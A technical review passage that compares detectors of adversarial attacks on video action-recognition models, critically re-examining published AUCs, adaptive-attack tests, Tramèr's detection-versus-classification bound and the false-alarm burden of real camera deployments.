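The explanation fails for shuffling. Its lowest AUC, 0.211, came from PGD-v on SlowFast, where the model was 92% confident on average. Against flickering, which left the models least confident overall, its AUC was always above 0.59. In all five pairs on SlowFast, higher confidence in the wrong prediction came with a lower AUC, contrary to the explanation. These results fit a different explanation, in which a confident wrong prediction survives the shuffle and so looks more stable than the prediction for a clean video.

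That result is hard to reconcile with Hwang and colleagues' original shuffling defence, which restored most of SlowFast's accuracy under I-FGSM, an attack similar to PGD. A detector that flagged every changed label in that experiment would have an AUC of at least 0.92. But their experiment used about half the pixel limit of the PGD-v test and a milder form of shuffling. The pixel limit is more likely to explain the difference, because shuffling performs worse as PGD-v gets stronger.

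### Stronger and weaker attacks

Mumcu and Yilmaz ran the PGD-v tests at five strengths. The default limits the change to each pixel to 0.03 of the pixel range, and they added limits of 0.003, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. They chose the lowest limit so that the attack would still fool the models and the highest so that the noise wouldn't be too visible.

Shuffling did badly against strong attacks on every model except MViT, with an AUC of just 0.06 on SlowFast at the two highest limits. AdvIT did badly against weak attacks on all four models. The performance of both versions of VLAD hardly changed with attack strength.

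In action recognition, AdvIT has more trouble detecting weak attacks, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that larger perturbations were harder to detect in pose estimation and object detection. A weak attack may leave an action-recognition model less confident, which would lower AdvIT's score for the reasons above. Neither study includes enough measurements to confirm this explanation, but given both results, it is unsafe to assume that AdvIT gets steadily better or worse as an attack gets stronger.

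The weakest setting is also somewhat artificial. On the usual scale, 0.003 of the pixel range is about three quarters of one step in 8-bit video. Saving the clip in that format would round each change to zero or a full step, so the file would contain a different perturbation from the one tested.

VLAD's stability is a good sign, but the sweep used only PGD-v, the attack VLAD already detects best. It doesn't show how well VLAD would detect a fainter or stronger flicker, or a One Frame Attack with a tighter pixel limit. On images, Mumcu and Yilmaz found that VLAD and their newer detector, Layer Regression, were similarly steady when they varied the limit for PGD on ViT from 4 to 128 out of 255, but that test also used only PGD.

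### Layer Regression on four of the cases

In 2025, Mumcu and Yilmaz compared Layer Regression, which predicts a network's late features from earlier ones, with the three older detectors. They used two of the four attacks and two of the four models.

| Attack | Target model | Layer Regression | VLAD | Shuffling | AdvIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-v | MViT | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Flickering | MViT | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
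| PGD-v | X3D | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Flickering | X3D | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The figures for the older detectors match the 2024 results with the third decimal cut off, so they were almost certainly copied rather than measured again. Dropping that decimal also shifts the averages slightly, and VLAD's average is 0.92 when calculated from the full figures.

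Layer Regression's lead is therefore less than 0.02, and most of it comes from PGD-v on MViT. The VLAD column shows the one-hot version. Raw VLAD had an AUC of 0.990 against PGD-v on MViT, level with Layer Regression. Against PGD-v on X3D, raw VLAD had 0.989 and Layer Regression had 0.95. The flickering results are more interesting because Layer Regression matched one-hot VLAD without needing a second large model. It also ran far faster in the image tests.

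The comparison leaves out FGSM-v and the One Frame Attack. Its four cases justify a full test of Layer Regression on video, but they are too few to show that it is better than VLAD.

### AdvIT against smoother attacks

Song and colleagues tested AdvIT on very different attacks while evaluating SECVID, their method for correcting adversarial videos. They used U3D, Geo-Trap and StyleFool to make 3,911 adversarial videos from UCF-101 and HMDB-51 videos that the target models, C3D and I3D, had classified correctly. The table gives the share of adversarial videos that AdvIT flagged.

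| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool, untargeted | 31.2% | 25.0% | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| StyleFool, targeted | 17.5% | 15.4% | 15.5% | 13.9% |
| U3D, untargeted | 12.0% | 15.9% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Geo-Trap, untargeted | 19.7% | 10.5% | 19.7% | 9.2% |
| Geo-Trap, targeted | 16.7% | 19.6% | 11.9% | 9.8% |

AdvIT detected about 15% of all the videos. Some of the differences in the table mean little because some groups are small, with sizes ranging from 32 to 602 videos. For example, the 25.0% for StyleFool on C3D and HMDB-51 is 8 videos out of 32, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 42%.

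One would expect low detection rates for attacks that change smoothly over time, and Song and colleagues explain their results that way. These rates aren't directly comparable with the AUCs above because they come from a single threshold, at which AdvIT flagged 3.2% of clean UCF-101 videos and 4.1% of clean HMDB-51 videos. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks and caused more false alarms. The two studies also share no attack, target model or dataset, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the attacks themselves.

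The two studies may not have tested the same detector. AdvIT normally runs the target model on the real and the rebuilt frames, so its false positive rate should depend on the model. Yet Song and colleagues report identical false positive rates for C3D and I3D, and state that AdvIT's detection rates don't depend on the classifier. They may have used a version that measures inconsistency differently. They also replaced the original optical-flow network with a faster one, SpyNet. The low detection rates are good evidence that their version misses these attacks, but weaker evidence that AdvIT as Xiao and colleagues described it would miss them too.

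### Two meanings of "detection success rate"

Song and colleagues compare AdvIT with SECVID and six other defences using a "detection success rate". For AdvIT, this is the share of adversarial videos it flags, but for all the others it is the share that the protected model classifies correctly. SECVID's rates range from 79.2% to 100%, and the study reports improvements over AdvIT of roughly 400% to 520%, but these percentages compare SECVID's rate of correct classification with AdvIT's rate of detection.

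Classifying an adversarial video correctly is harder than detecting it, because a defence that changes one wrong label to another still reveals the attack. One defence, which applies simple image transformations such as cropping and rotation, has a correct-classification rate of 0.0% against several Geo-Trap groups. It could still have detected every attack in those groups by changing each video's label.

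Used as a detector that flags every changed label, SECVID would catch at least 79% of the videos in every group. But its false positive rate is higher than Song and colleagues report. They multiply the accuracy that SECVID loses on clean videos by the unprotected model's accuracy, when they should have divided to get the share of correctly classified videos that SECVID then mislabels. On UCF-101, C3D's accuracy falls from 78.3% to 73.7%, a loss of 4.6 points. Dividing that loss by 78.3% gives a false positive rate of 5.9%, rather than the published 3.6%.

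| Target model and dataset | AdvIT | SECVID, published | SECVID, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 4.1% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The recalculated figures are minimums, because SECVID may also correct some clean videos that the model had misclassified, which would hide part of the loss. By these figures, SECVID has fewer false alarms than AdvIT in at most two of the four settings, not three. It would still detect these attacks much better, catching several times as many with a fairly similar number of false alarms.

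### Who ran the tests

In each of these comparisons, the researchers who ran the test had also developed the winning method. VLAD won in 2024, Layer Regression beat VLAD in a 2025 test by the same two researchers, and SECVID won in the study that introduced it. The same is true of *PAT*. This could happen without any unfairness, because researchers know how to get the best out of their own method and tend to pick attacks that expose the problem it solves.

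AdvIT looked close to perfect in its first tests, but two other groups later got an average AUC of 0.55 and a detection rate of about 15%. Nobody else seems to have run a comparable test of VLAD or Layer Regression on video. VLAD's lead over AdvIT and shuffling is large enough that it would probably still beat them under different settings, but its AUC of 0.91 could well be lower on attacks and models that its developers didn't choose.

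### Newer video transformers

The newest target model in any of these comparisons is MViT, from 2021. No published test of a detector seems to cover the large pretrained video transformers that have since become common, such as VideoMAEv2 and InternVideo2. The benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues includes both, along with Video Swin, TimeSformer and many others, but all ten of its defences try to correct the video rather than detect attacks. Lu and colleagues used the public VideoMAE network to attack a model built on it, cutting the model's average precision from 53% to 3%, but they didn't test a detector either.

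The benchmark's attacks produced perturbations that vary a lot in size between models. The mean squared change per pixel value was 6.0 on MViTv2, the successor to MViT, and 15.7 on TAdaFormer. AdvIT and shuffling are both sensitive to attack strength, so their results could differ between these two models for that reason alone.

The attacks in the benchmark also stop once they meet a stopping condition, and on most models they took well under 20 steps on average. If they stop as soon as the label changes, the model may have low confidence in the wrong label. These attacks would then be harder to detect by comparing probabilities than PGD-v, which runs all its steps.

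ActionCLIP, an action classifier built from CLIP, would be an especially useful target for testing VLAD. The benchmark's attacks succeeded against it 72% of the time, one of the highest rates among the 19 models with published results. Nobody appears to have tested whether the attacked videos also fool CLIP.

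## How detectors fare against attackers who know about them

Attackers who know which detector is running have an advantage even with existing attacks. Against AdvIT, for example, they can choose flickering, which it detects poorly, over PGD-v. With a copy of the detector, they can choose the best attack for each video. If a detector catches 90% of the clips from each of four attacks and its misses are independent, at least one of the four versions gets past it for about 34% of videos (1 − 0.9⁴). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend counting a defence as successful on an input only if it withstands every attack tried on that input. A table with one AUC per attack can't show how many videos meet that standard.

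A detector's security depends on its lowest detection rate over all the attacks that the perturbation limit allows. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed against the detector, so it gives only an upper bound on that rate and doesn't show how far off the bound is. Attacks designed against the detector can lower the measured rate further. An adaptive test, which uses such attacks, also gives an upper bound, but usually a much closer one.

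More test videos don't help with this. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for failures deliberately. They consider tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence "of very limited utility". Their standard comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only a key. A defence may rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace the secret and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs. VLAD's choice of CLIP would be a poor secret, since an attacker could guess it from a short list of popular models.

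### What a sound adaptive test requires

Under the guidelines, researchers should attack the whole system, including the detector, and adapt the attack to it. Running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because their developers tuned them against other targets. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, found that PGD came close to the worst case on a UCF-101 video classifier only within a narrow range of settings, and that some settings outside that range made the attack very weak.

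A failed attack may therefore mean a weak attack instead of a strong defence. Carlini and colleagues list several checks for this:

- Raising the perturbation limit should make the attack succeed more often, until it always succeeds.
- An attack that refines its perturbation over many steps should beat a one-step attack.
- An attacker with full access should do better than one who sees only the outputs.
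- The adaptive attack should beat every static one.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.

The attacks also need to differ from each other. Testing both I-FGSM and PGD adds little, because they are nearly the same apart from PGD's random starting point. For a defence that rejects inputs, the guidelines also recommend reporting accuracy on clean data and a full ROC curve.

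Many early image detectors failed adaptive tests, as Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, notes.

### AdvIT and VLAD

No detector covered here seems to have an adaptive result for action recognition, with the possible exception of AdvIT. Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvIT's detection was almost unchanged under an adaptive attack that took account of the random noise it adds, but this claim probably applies only to segmentation, pose estimation and object detection. Their supplement describes the adaptive test in terms of Houdini and DAG, the attacks they used for those three tasks, and gives no adaptive version of the sparse attack they used for action recognition. It also defines the test for one frame at a time, while AdvIT's action-recognition score covers a whole clip.

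Extending it to action recognition would be risky because only one wrong label has to survive the rebuilding there, rather than a whole map of pixel labels.

Xiao and colleagues also found that perturbations made against one optical-flow network rarely worked when AdvIT used another. A defender could try to keep the choice of network secret, but this has the same weakness as hiding the use of CLIP.

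Mumcu and Yilmaz tested VLAD only against static attacks. They list an attack that also fools the vision-language model as a limitation, but didn't test one. The earlier image results, for attacks on CLIP and for a second model too similar to the target, suggest that detection performance would drop a lot. No one knows how often an attacker could make both models agree on a wrong label across 32 frames, or how large a perturbation that would take.

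### Layer Regression

Layer Regression has been tested against an adaptive attack on images but not on video. Mumcu and Yilmaz ran the test with the image transformer ViT as the target, at six perturbation limits.

| Limit, out of 255 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The AUC against ordinary PGD on ViT was 0.97 to 0.99, so knowing about the detector helped the attacker. But the AUC stays flat as the perturbation limit rises, which fails the first of the checks above. Any perturbation allowed at a limit of 8 is also allowed at 128, where an attacker could turn any image uniform grey. Since the attack gained nothing from the larger limit, it probably missed much better perturbations, which makes 0.80 an upper estimate too.

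The AUC measures how well the detector recognises successful attacks but leaves out how often attacks succeed. If having to evade the detector made the attack fool ViT less often, the AUC alone would understate the protection.

The paper also reports an average AUC of 0.98 against AutoAttack, which other researchers have used as an adaptive test. Mumcu and Yilmaz point out that AutoAttack uses no knowledge of the detector, so this result does not measure how the detector performs against an attacker who knows about it.

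### USAD and other image results

*USAD* reports results against adaptive attacks for its full test and for each of its two statistics separately. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 batches that each detected when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 4/255. In each adaptive test, the attacker tried to evade the statistic named in that row.

| Statistic | Static, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Static, 50 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
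|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy (VD) | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy (PCD) | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| Full test | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

VD has better static results than PCD, but it does worse at both batch sizes against an informed attacker. *USAD* suggests that an attacker can easily restore the normal spread of the features, which VD measures, but has more trouble removing the features' sensitivity to noise without making the attack fail.

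The full test caught a surprisingly high 82% of the ten-image batches. If VD and PCD ran separately and missed batches independently, together they would catch about 50% (1 − 0.81 × 0.61). Hiding from one statistic may expose the attack to the other, or the combined score may be harder to attack well. Running the attacks aimed at VD and PCD against the full test would help decide between these explanations. The batches contained only attacked images, which is the easiest case for this kind of detector, and the paper's video experiment used a static attack.

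The response-profile detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far did about as well as Layer Regression in its own adaptive test, which also used still images.

### Randomised detectors

AdvIT, shuffling and the adaptive version of Layer Regression all make a random choice for each input. This follows the cryptographic standard, since the attacker can know the method and the possible choices but not which one comes next. A perturbation tuned to one choice may fail under another, so the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most choices, which is harder and may require a larger change to the video.

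Randomness helps only if the random choices differ in ways that affect the attack. Layer Regression joins its three slices in random order, but an attacker can consider all six possible orders. With the settings described earlier, the shuffling defence can arrange a 32-frame clip in more than a billion ways, but none of them changes a pattern shared by every frame.

Hwang and colleagues also computed each frame's perturbation separately. The four models still misclassified 88% to 99% of the clips, nearly as many as under ordinary I-FGSM. An attacker can therefore give up the pattern over time that shuffling disrupts with little loss in success rate, although the position of each frame's perturbation still matters.

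An attacker can also submit the same clip repeatedly. If a detector catches the clip with a probability of 90% on each independent try, the clip has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting through at least once in ten tries. Each failed try raises an alarm, so repeated attempts matter most where the operator discards flagged clips without investigating who sent them.

Randomness also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because it disrupts the attack used to test it. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks relying only on a model's outputs do badly against randomised models. They advise testers to optimise over the whole range of random choices and to confirm that the attack works when the choice is fixed. Layer Regression's adaptive results give a single AUC for each limit, so they don't separate the effect of the random order from the strength of the detector. Mumcu and Yilmaz call the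 technique promising but in need of more research.

The closest thing to an adaptive test on video is the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, in which shuffling frames restored almost no accuracy under I-FGSM. The benchmark measured correction rather than detection, but it gives little reason to expect random frame order to offer much protection.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

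Detection looks like an easier task than correct classification, but Tramèr proved that the gap is smaller than it seems.

Treat the target model and detector as one system f, which either labels a clip or rejects it. The system is robust on a clip X at distance ε if it labels X correctly and, for every altered clip within ε of X, either gives the correct label or rejects. The theorem turns such a system into a classifier g that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given a clip X̂, which may be attacked, g works as follows:

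1. Run f on X̂. If f gives a label, output it.
2. If f rejects X̂, search all the clips within ε/2 of X̂ for one that f accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such clip, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved X to X̂, a distance of at most ε/2. The search always finds a clip, because X is within ε/2 of X̂ and f accepts it. The search may find another clip X′ first, but X′ is also within ε/2 of X̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of X. Since f never gives a wrong label within that distance, its label for X′ is correct. If f fails on a share β of clips at distance ε, g therefore fails on at most the same share at ε/2.

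The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. This search is too large to run in practice. A clip of 32 frames at 112 × 112 pixels has about 1.2 million colour values. With ε/2 = 4 steps, each can be set to up to nine levels, so the number of candidate clips has more than a million digits.

The converse builds a detector for distance ε from a classifier g that is robust at ε/2. The detector labels a clip X̂ with g, then rejects it if g gives any clip within ε/2 of X̂ a different label. Suppose the detector accepted an attacked clip X̂, within ε of the original clip X, with a wrong label. The clip halfway between X and X̂ lies within ε/2 of both. It would need the wrong label, because the detector found no disagreement around X̂, and also the right label, because g is robust around X. It can't have both, so no such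 attack exists.

This detector's robustness comes with false alarms, because it rejects every clean clip that has a differently labelled clip within ε/2. If g labels 62% of clean clips correctly but is robust on only 46%, the detector accepts and correctly labels 46% of clean clips.

Both results require a distance metric, such as the largest change to any pixel value. They don't directly cover patches, whose usual size measure violates the triangle inequality, or unrestricted attacks such as StyleFool.

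### Checking detectors against classifiers

The theorem lets researchers compare a detector with the much better tested results for robust classifiers. A detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the target model's error on clean data add up to a limit on how often the whole system fails:

failure rate ≤ false positive rate + miss rate + clean error.

Tramèr applied this to 14 published image detectors, assuming their results held for every attack within the stated limit. Twelve of those results would imply a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. The table shows four detectors discussed earlier. The L2 limits cap the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value.

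| Detector | Images | Detection limit ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |

None of the papers on the 12 detectors claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested their detectors against static attacks, and stronger attacks later defeated some of those detectors.

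An adaptive test can fail this check too. On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector had a clean error of 5% and, against adaptive attacks, a miss rate of at most 19% and a false positive rate of at most 20%. Those figures imply a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier had 10%. Their test on handwritten digits allowed perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so a strong enough attack would have reduced the detector to chance.

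Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. The implied classifier needs an impossible amount of computation, and unlimited computation might make classifiers much more robust. He doubts it would, because the evidence on images suggests that the main limit is training data, and turning a detector into a classifier adds none. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, also fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector was robust on 37% of images at a perturbation size of 8/255, and a certified classifier was robust on 39% at 4/255.

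Tramèr left out detectors that report only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't fix the two error rates at any threshold. It does give a loose bound. If the true positive rate never exceeds the false positive rate by more than J, the area under the ROC curve is at most ½ + J − J²/2. Solving for J shows that at least one threshold satisfies

false positive rate + miss rate ≤ √(2(1 − AUC)).

For Layer Regression's adaptive AUC of 0.81 at a limit of 128, the bound is 0.62. If that AUC held against every attack, some classifier would withstand changes of 64 out of 255 on at least 38% of the images that ViT labels correctly. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 5% accuracy at 13 out of 255, so the AUC at the largest limit is almost certainly too high. At a limit of 8, the same calculation gives 34% for changes of 4 out of 255, which would be unremarkable.

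### How robust trained video models are

Adversarial training gives the best available comparison for video. Kinfu and Vidal's 3D network initially labelled 92.3% of clean UCF-101 clips correctly and about 2% under attack. After adversarial training with a well-tuned attack, it labelled 28.8% of clean clips correctly and between 9% and 21% under attack, depending on the limit on pixel changes. Training with weaker attacks generally gave higher accuracy on both clean and attacked clips.

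Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, report much higher figures. Their best model, a Video Swin Transformer, had these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Clean | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 61.7% | 46.2% | 42.4% | 39.2% | 37.3% |
| HMDB-51 | 48.0% | 35.7% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 31.0% |

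Their separate PGD results are less reliable. One model they trained for comparison correctly labelled 15.7% of clean HMDB-51 clips but 26.4% under PGD. A competent attacker can't raise a model's accuracy on the same clips, because they can always leave the clips unchanged. The AutoAttack figures don't have this problem, but they may still be too high, because an attack designed for a model's structure can lower its accuracy much further, as one did with the mixture-of-experts model described earlier.

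### What the video claims would imply

The version of VLAD that uses raw probabilities had an AUC of 0.990 against PGD-v on MViT, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. By the bound above, some threshold has a combined error of at most 14%. If the detector did this well against every attack within the limit, it would imply a classifier that was robust at about 4/255 on at least 86% of the clips that MViT labels correctly. That is 69% of all clips, assuming MViT labels 80% of Kinetics-400 clips correctly. The implied classifier's accuracy on attacked clips, with 400 classes, would be higher than that of Wang and colleagues' model on clean clips with 101 classes.

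The claim becomes more extreme with larger perturbations. VLAD's AUC hardly changed when the PGD-v limit rose to 0.3 of the pixel range. If the AUC stayed near 0.99, the implied classifier would withstand changes of half that size, about 38 out of 255, on a similar share of clips. The Video Swin model's accuracy was already down to 37% at 16 out of 255.

The calculation is consistent with Mumcu and Yilmaz's measurements, which cover only the detection of PGD-v, but it suggests that their result can't extend to every other perturbation of the same size.

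The check can also give a rough estimate for a detector on UCF-101 at 8/255. The best classifier is 62% accurate on clean clips and 46% accurate at 10/255, so its accuracy at 4/255 should lie between those figures. If a detector implied no better classifier, its minimum total failure rate would be between 38% and 54%. If the target model mislabels 10% of clean clips and the operator accepts a 5% false positive rate, the minimum share of clips the detector would miss under the strongest attacks would be between 23% and 39%.

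That estimate could be too pessimistic, because the best video classifiers today are probably far from the best possible. Wang and colleagues trained theirs in under two hours, and even with ordinary training the same network reached only 60% accuracy on clean clips, compared with 92% for Kinfu and Vidal's pretrained network. They also describe the amount of computation required as a major obstacle to adversarial training on video, so Tramèr's argument that data is the main limit is weaker for video than for images. More robust video classifiers would raise the level of detection that counts as plausible under the check.

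## Whether the reported scores predict useful alarms

An operator would still have to pick one threshold and deal with the alarms it produces, even if no attacker knew about the detector and its AUC held up in use. AUC averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. Three fifths of that range is above 40%, though nobody would run a detector that flags 40% of clean clips. The range below 1%, where a busy system would have to operate, can add at most 0.01 to the AUC.

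### Two detectors with the same AUC

Suppose detector A's ROC curve rises in a straight line to a true positive rate of 83% at a false positive rate of 1%, then climbs slowly to 100% at a false positive rate of 100%. Detector B's curve rises in a straight line to a true positive rate of 100% at a false positive rate of 18% and stays there. Both detectors have an AUC of 0.91.

| False positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: true positive rate |
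|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 6% |
| 5% | 84% | 28% |
| 10% | 85% | 56% |
| 18% | 86% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 100% |

An AUC of 0.91 is also VLAD's average on video. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe VLAD as having high true positive rates at very low false positive rates, but their results are all AUCs, which can't show whether VLAD is more like A or B. At a false positive rate f, an AUC guarantees only that

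true positive rate ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/f.

An AUC of 0.911 doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch any attacks at a false positive rate below 8.9%. Even VLAD's best single result, 0.990, is compatible with catching no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Real curves are rarely that bad, but in the object-detection tests of *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026), the true positive rate for one of the attacks rose only once the false positive rate reached about 10%.

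Researchers detecting AI-generated video have started to report results at low false positive rates. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) uses 1%, because wrongly flagging a real video harms someone. *CivicBench* (2026) uses 5%, because a fact-checker can follow up only a few false alarms.

A detector that scores well on a benchmark can do very poorly on new videos. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on fake videos from nine sources. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught an average of 0.4% to 1.7% of the fakes, depending on the source. Guessing would have caught 1%. The best detector had an AUC of 0.93 on a public benchmark but only 0.61 on the new videos. These detectors look for signs that a video was AI-generated, so their results don't carry over to VLAD or AdvIT, but nobody has ruled out a similar drop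 for adversarial videos.

### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of clips is adversarial, the true positive rate is t and the false positive rate is f, that share is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Song and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3.2% for AdvIT on UCF-101. If a detector with that rate catches 90% of attacks, and one clip in 1,000 is adversarial, it will catch 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 clips. It will also flag about 3,200 of the 99,900 clean clips, so only about 2.7% of its alarms will be real.

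| Adversarial clips | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test set) | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

The 90% detection rate is too high for AdvIT. At the threshold that gave a 3.2% false-positive rate, it caught only about 15% of the adversarial UCF-101 videos. If one clip in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.5% of AdvIT's alarms would be real.

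*USAD* makes the same argument for images. With a false positive rate of 5%, a detector that checks inputs one at a time raises about 50 false alarms per 1,000 inputs, but those inputs might include only ten attacks, or one. For alarms to be useful, the false positive rate has to be well below the share of attacks. If one clip in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

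At 30 frames per second, one camera records 2,592,000 frames a day, or 162,000 clips of 16 frames. A false positive rate of 3.2% means about 5,200 false alarms a day, or one every 17 seconds. Reviewing each alarm for ten seconds would take more than 14 hours a day.

Those alarms would probably come in bursts, because consecutive clips show the same scene. A faulty lamp might set off hundreds in one evening. The operator could merge consecutive alarms into one incident. That would reduce the work but make it easier to dismiss a real attack during a burst.

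An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. *CivicBench* uses the term "framing" for small changes to real footage that make a detector flag it as generated. Someone could likewise flood an action-recognition system with clips that trigger the detector without fooling the target model, until the operator raises the threshold.

Existing tests are too small to measure false positive rates as low as a camera system needs. Mumcu and Yilmaz used about 1,550 clean videos per test. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.19%, or about 310 false alarms a day on one camera. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 0.0006%.

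### From flagged frames to flagged clips

Some detectors judge single frames and then combine the results, which makes the false positive rate for whole clips harder to predict. *PAT* flags a clip when at least three frames look adversarial. If a detector with that rule wrongly flagged 5% of clean frames, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 32% of clean 40-frame clips.

Neighbouring frames are so similar that the errors are unlikely to be independent. As a simple model, suppose that errors come in runs, so that all the frames in a run are either flagged or not flagged together. The average is still two flagged frames per clip, but the share of clean clips with an alarm changes:

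| Frames in each run | Clean clips flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 32% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 40 (whole clip) | 5% |

Dependence between frame errors usually lowers the false-alarm rate per clip, but errors that come in runs of four raise it, because a single run is enough to meet the three-frame rule. A developer can't calculate the clip rate from the frame rate without knowing how errors cluster. Running the complete detector on whole clean clips and counting the alarms is safer.

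### What the test sets leave out

Song and colleagues, like Mumcu and Yilmaz, count false alarms only on clean videos that the target model classifies correctly. This leaves out many videos when the model is weak. C3D classified 60.2% of clean HMDB-51 videos correctly, and AdvIT's false positive rate of 4.1% covers only those. Over all clean HMDB-51 videos, the rate could be from about 2% to 42%, depending on how many of the misclassified ones AdvIT flags.

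Both studies also leave out failed attacks, as does the video experiment in *USAD*. This makes sense if the aim is to catch wrong labels, but the scores then don't show what fraction of attempts succeed unnoticed. If the detector catches 90% of successful attacks, that fraction is 8% when the attack fools the model 80% of the time and 2% when it fools the model 20% of the time. Failed attempts are also useful evidence to someone looking for the attacker, and these tests don't show whether the detector would flag them.

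Test sets with equal numbers of clean and adversarial videos distort precision and overall accuracy, as the first row of the attack-frequency table shows, but not the AUC or the two error rates.

The clean videos used to set the threshold usually come from the same collection as the test videos. In the VLAD experiments, both came from one random sample of Kinetics-400. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) also sets its threshold on clean images and states that this ensures a false positive rate of at most 2%, but that limit is certain only for the images used to set the threshold.

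Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, measured how badly a detection threshold can fail on new data, using detectors of AI-generated video. They trained simple classifiers on features from several detectors and set each threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in the training benchmark. Then they applied the same thresholds to real clips from other collections. The table shows the results for classifiers trained on the AIGVDBench benchmark.

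| Features | AIGVDBench | Kinetics-400 | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| WaveRep, final scores | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| WaveRep, internal features | 5% | 60% | 100% |
| ReStraV | 5% | 10% | 90% |

Much of ReStraV's problem with the MSR-VTT clips comes from their low frame rate of 3 frames per second, because this detector tracks how a network's features change over time. Resampling AIGVDBench's own real clips to 8 frames per second raised ReStraV's false positive rate on them from 5% to 72%.

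When Cakiroglu and colleagues reset the thresholds using real clips from the new collection, the average false positive rates returned to between 4.1% and 6.8%. The detectors then caught fewer generated clips, and the size of the drop depended on how well each detector worked on that collection. The share caught fell from 39% to 22% for ReStraV, but only from 95% to 93% for WaveRep's final scores.

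*USAD* found an equally small loss of detection on images. With thresholds that flagged only 1% of clean batches from a newer photo collection, its two statistics still caught more than 99% of PGD batches. The PGD batches contained only attacked images, and the attack was static.

### Harmless changes that resemble attacks

Cameras and video software often alter footage. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues applied 18 kinds of change, each at five strengths, to the test videos of four datasets. The table shows the accuracy three models lost on Kinetics-400, in percentage points averaged over the five strengths. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested VLAD on the same three architectures.

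| Change | SlowFast | X3D | MViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36 | 29 | 7 |
| Blur | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Compression | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Camera rotation and shaking | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Frame order and timing | 5 | 4 | 4 |

These accuracy losses don't measure false positive rates, but they suggest where false alarms would come from. If noise makes SlowFast mislabel a clip that CLIP still labels correctly, VLAD is likely to flag the clip. VLAD would probably raise fewer such alarms when protecting MViT, which loses less accuracy.

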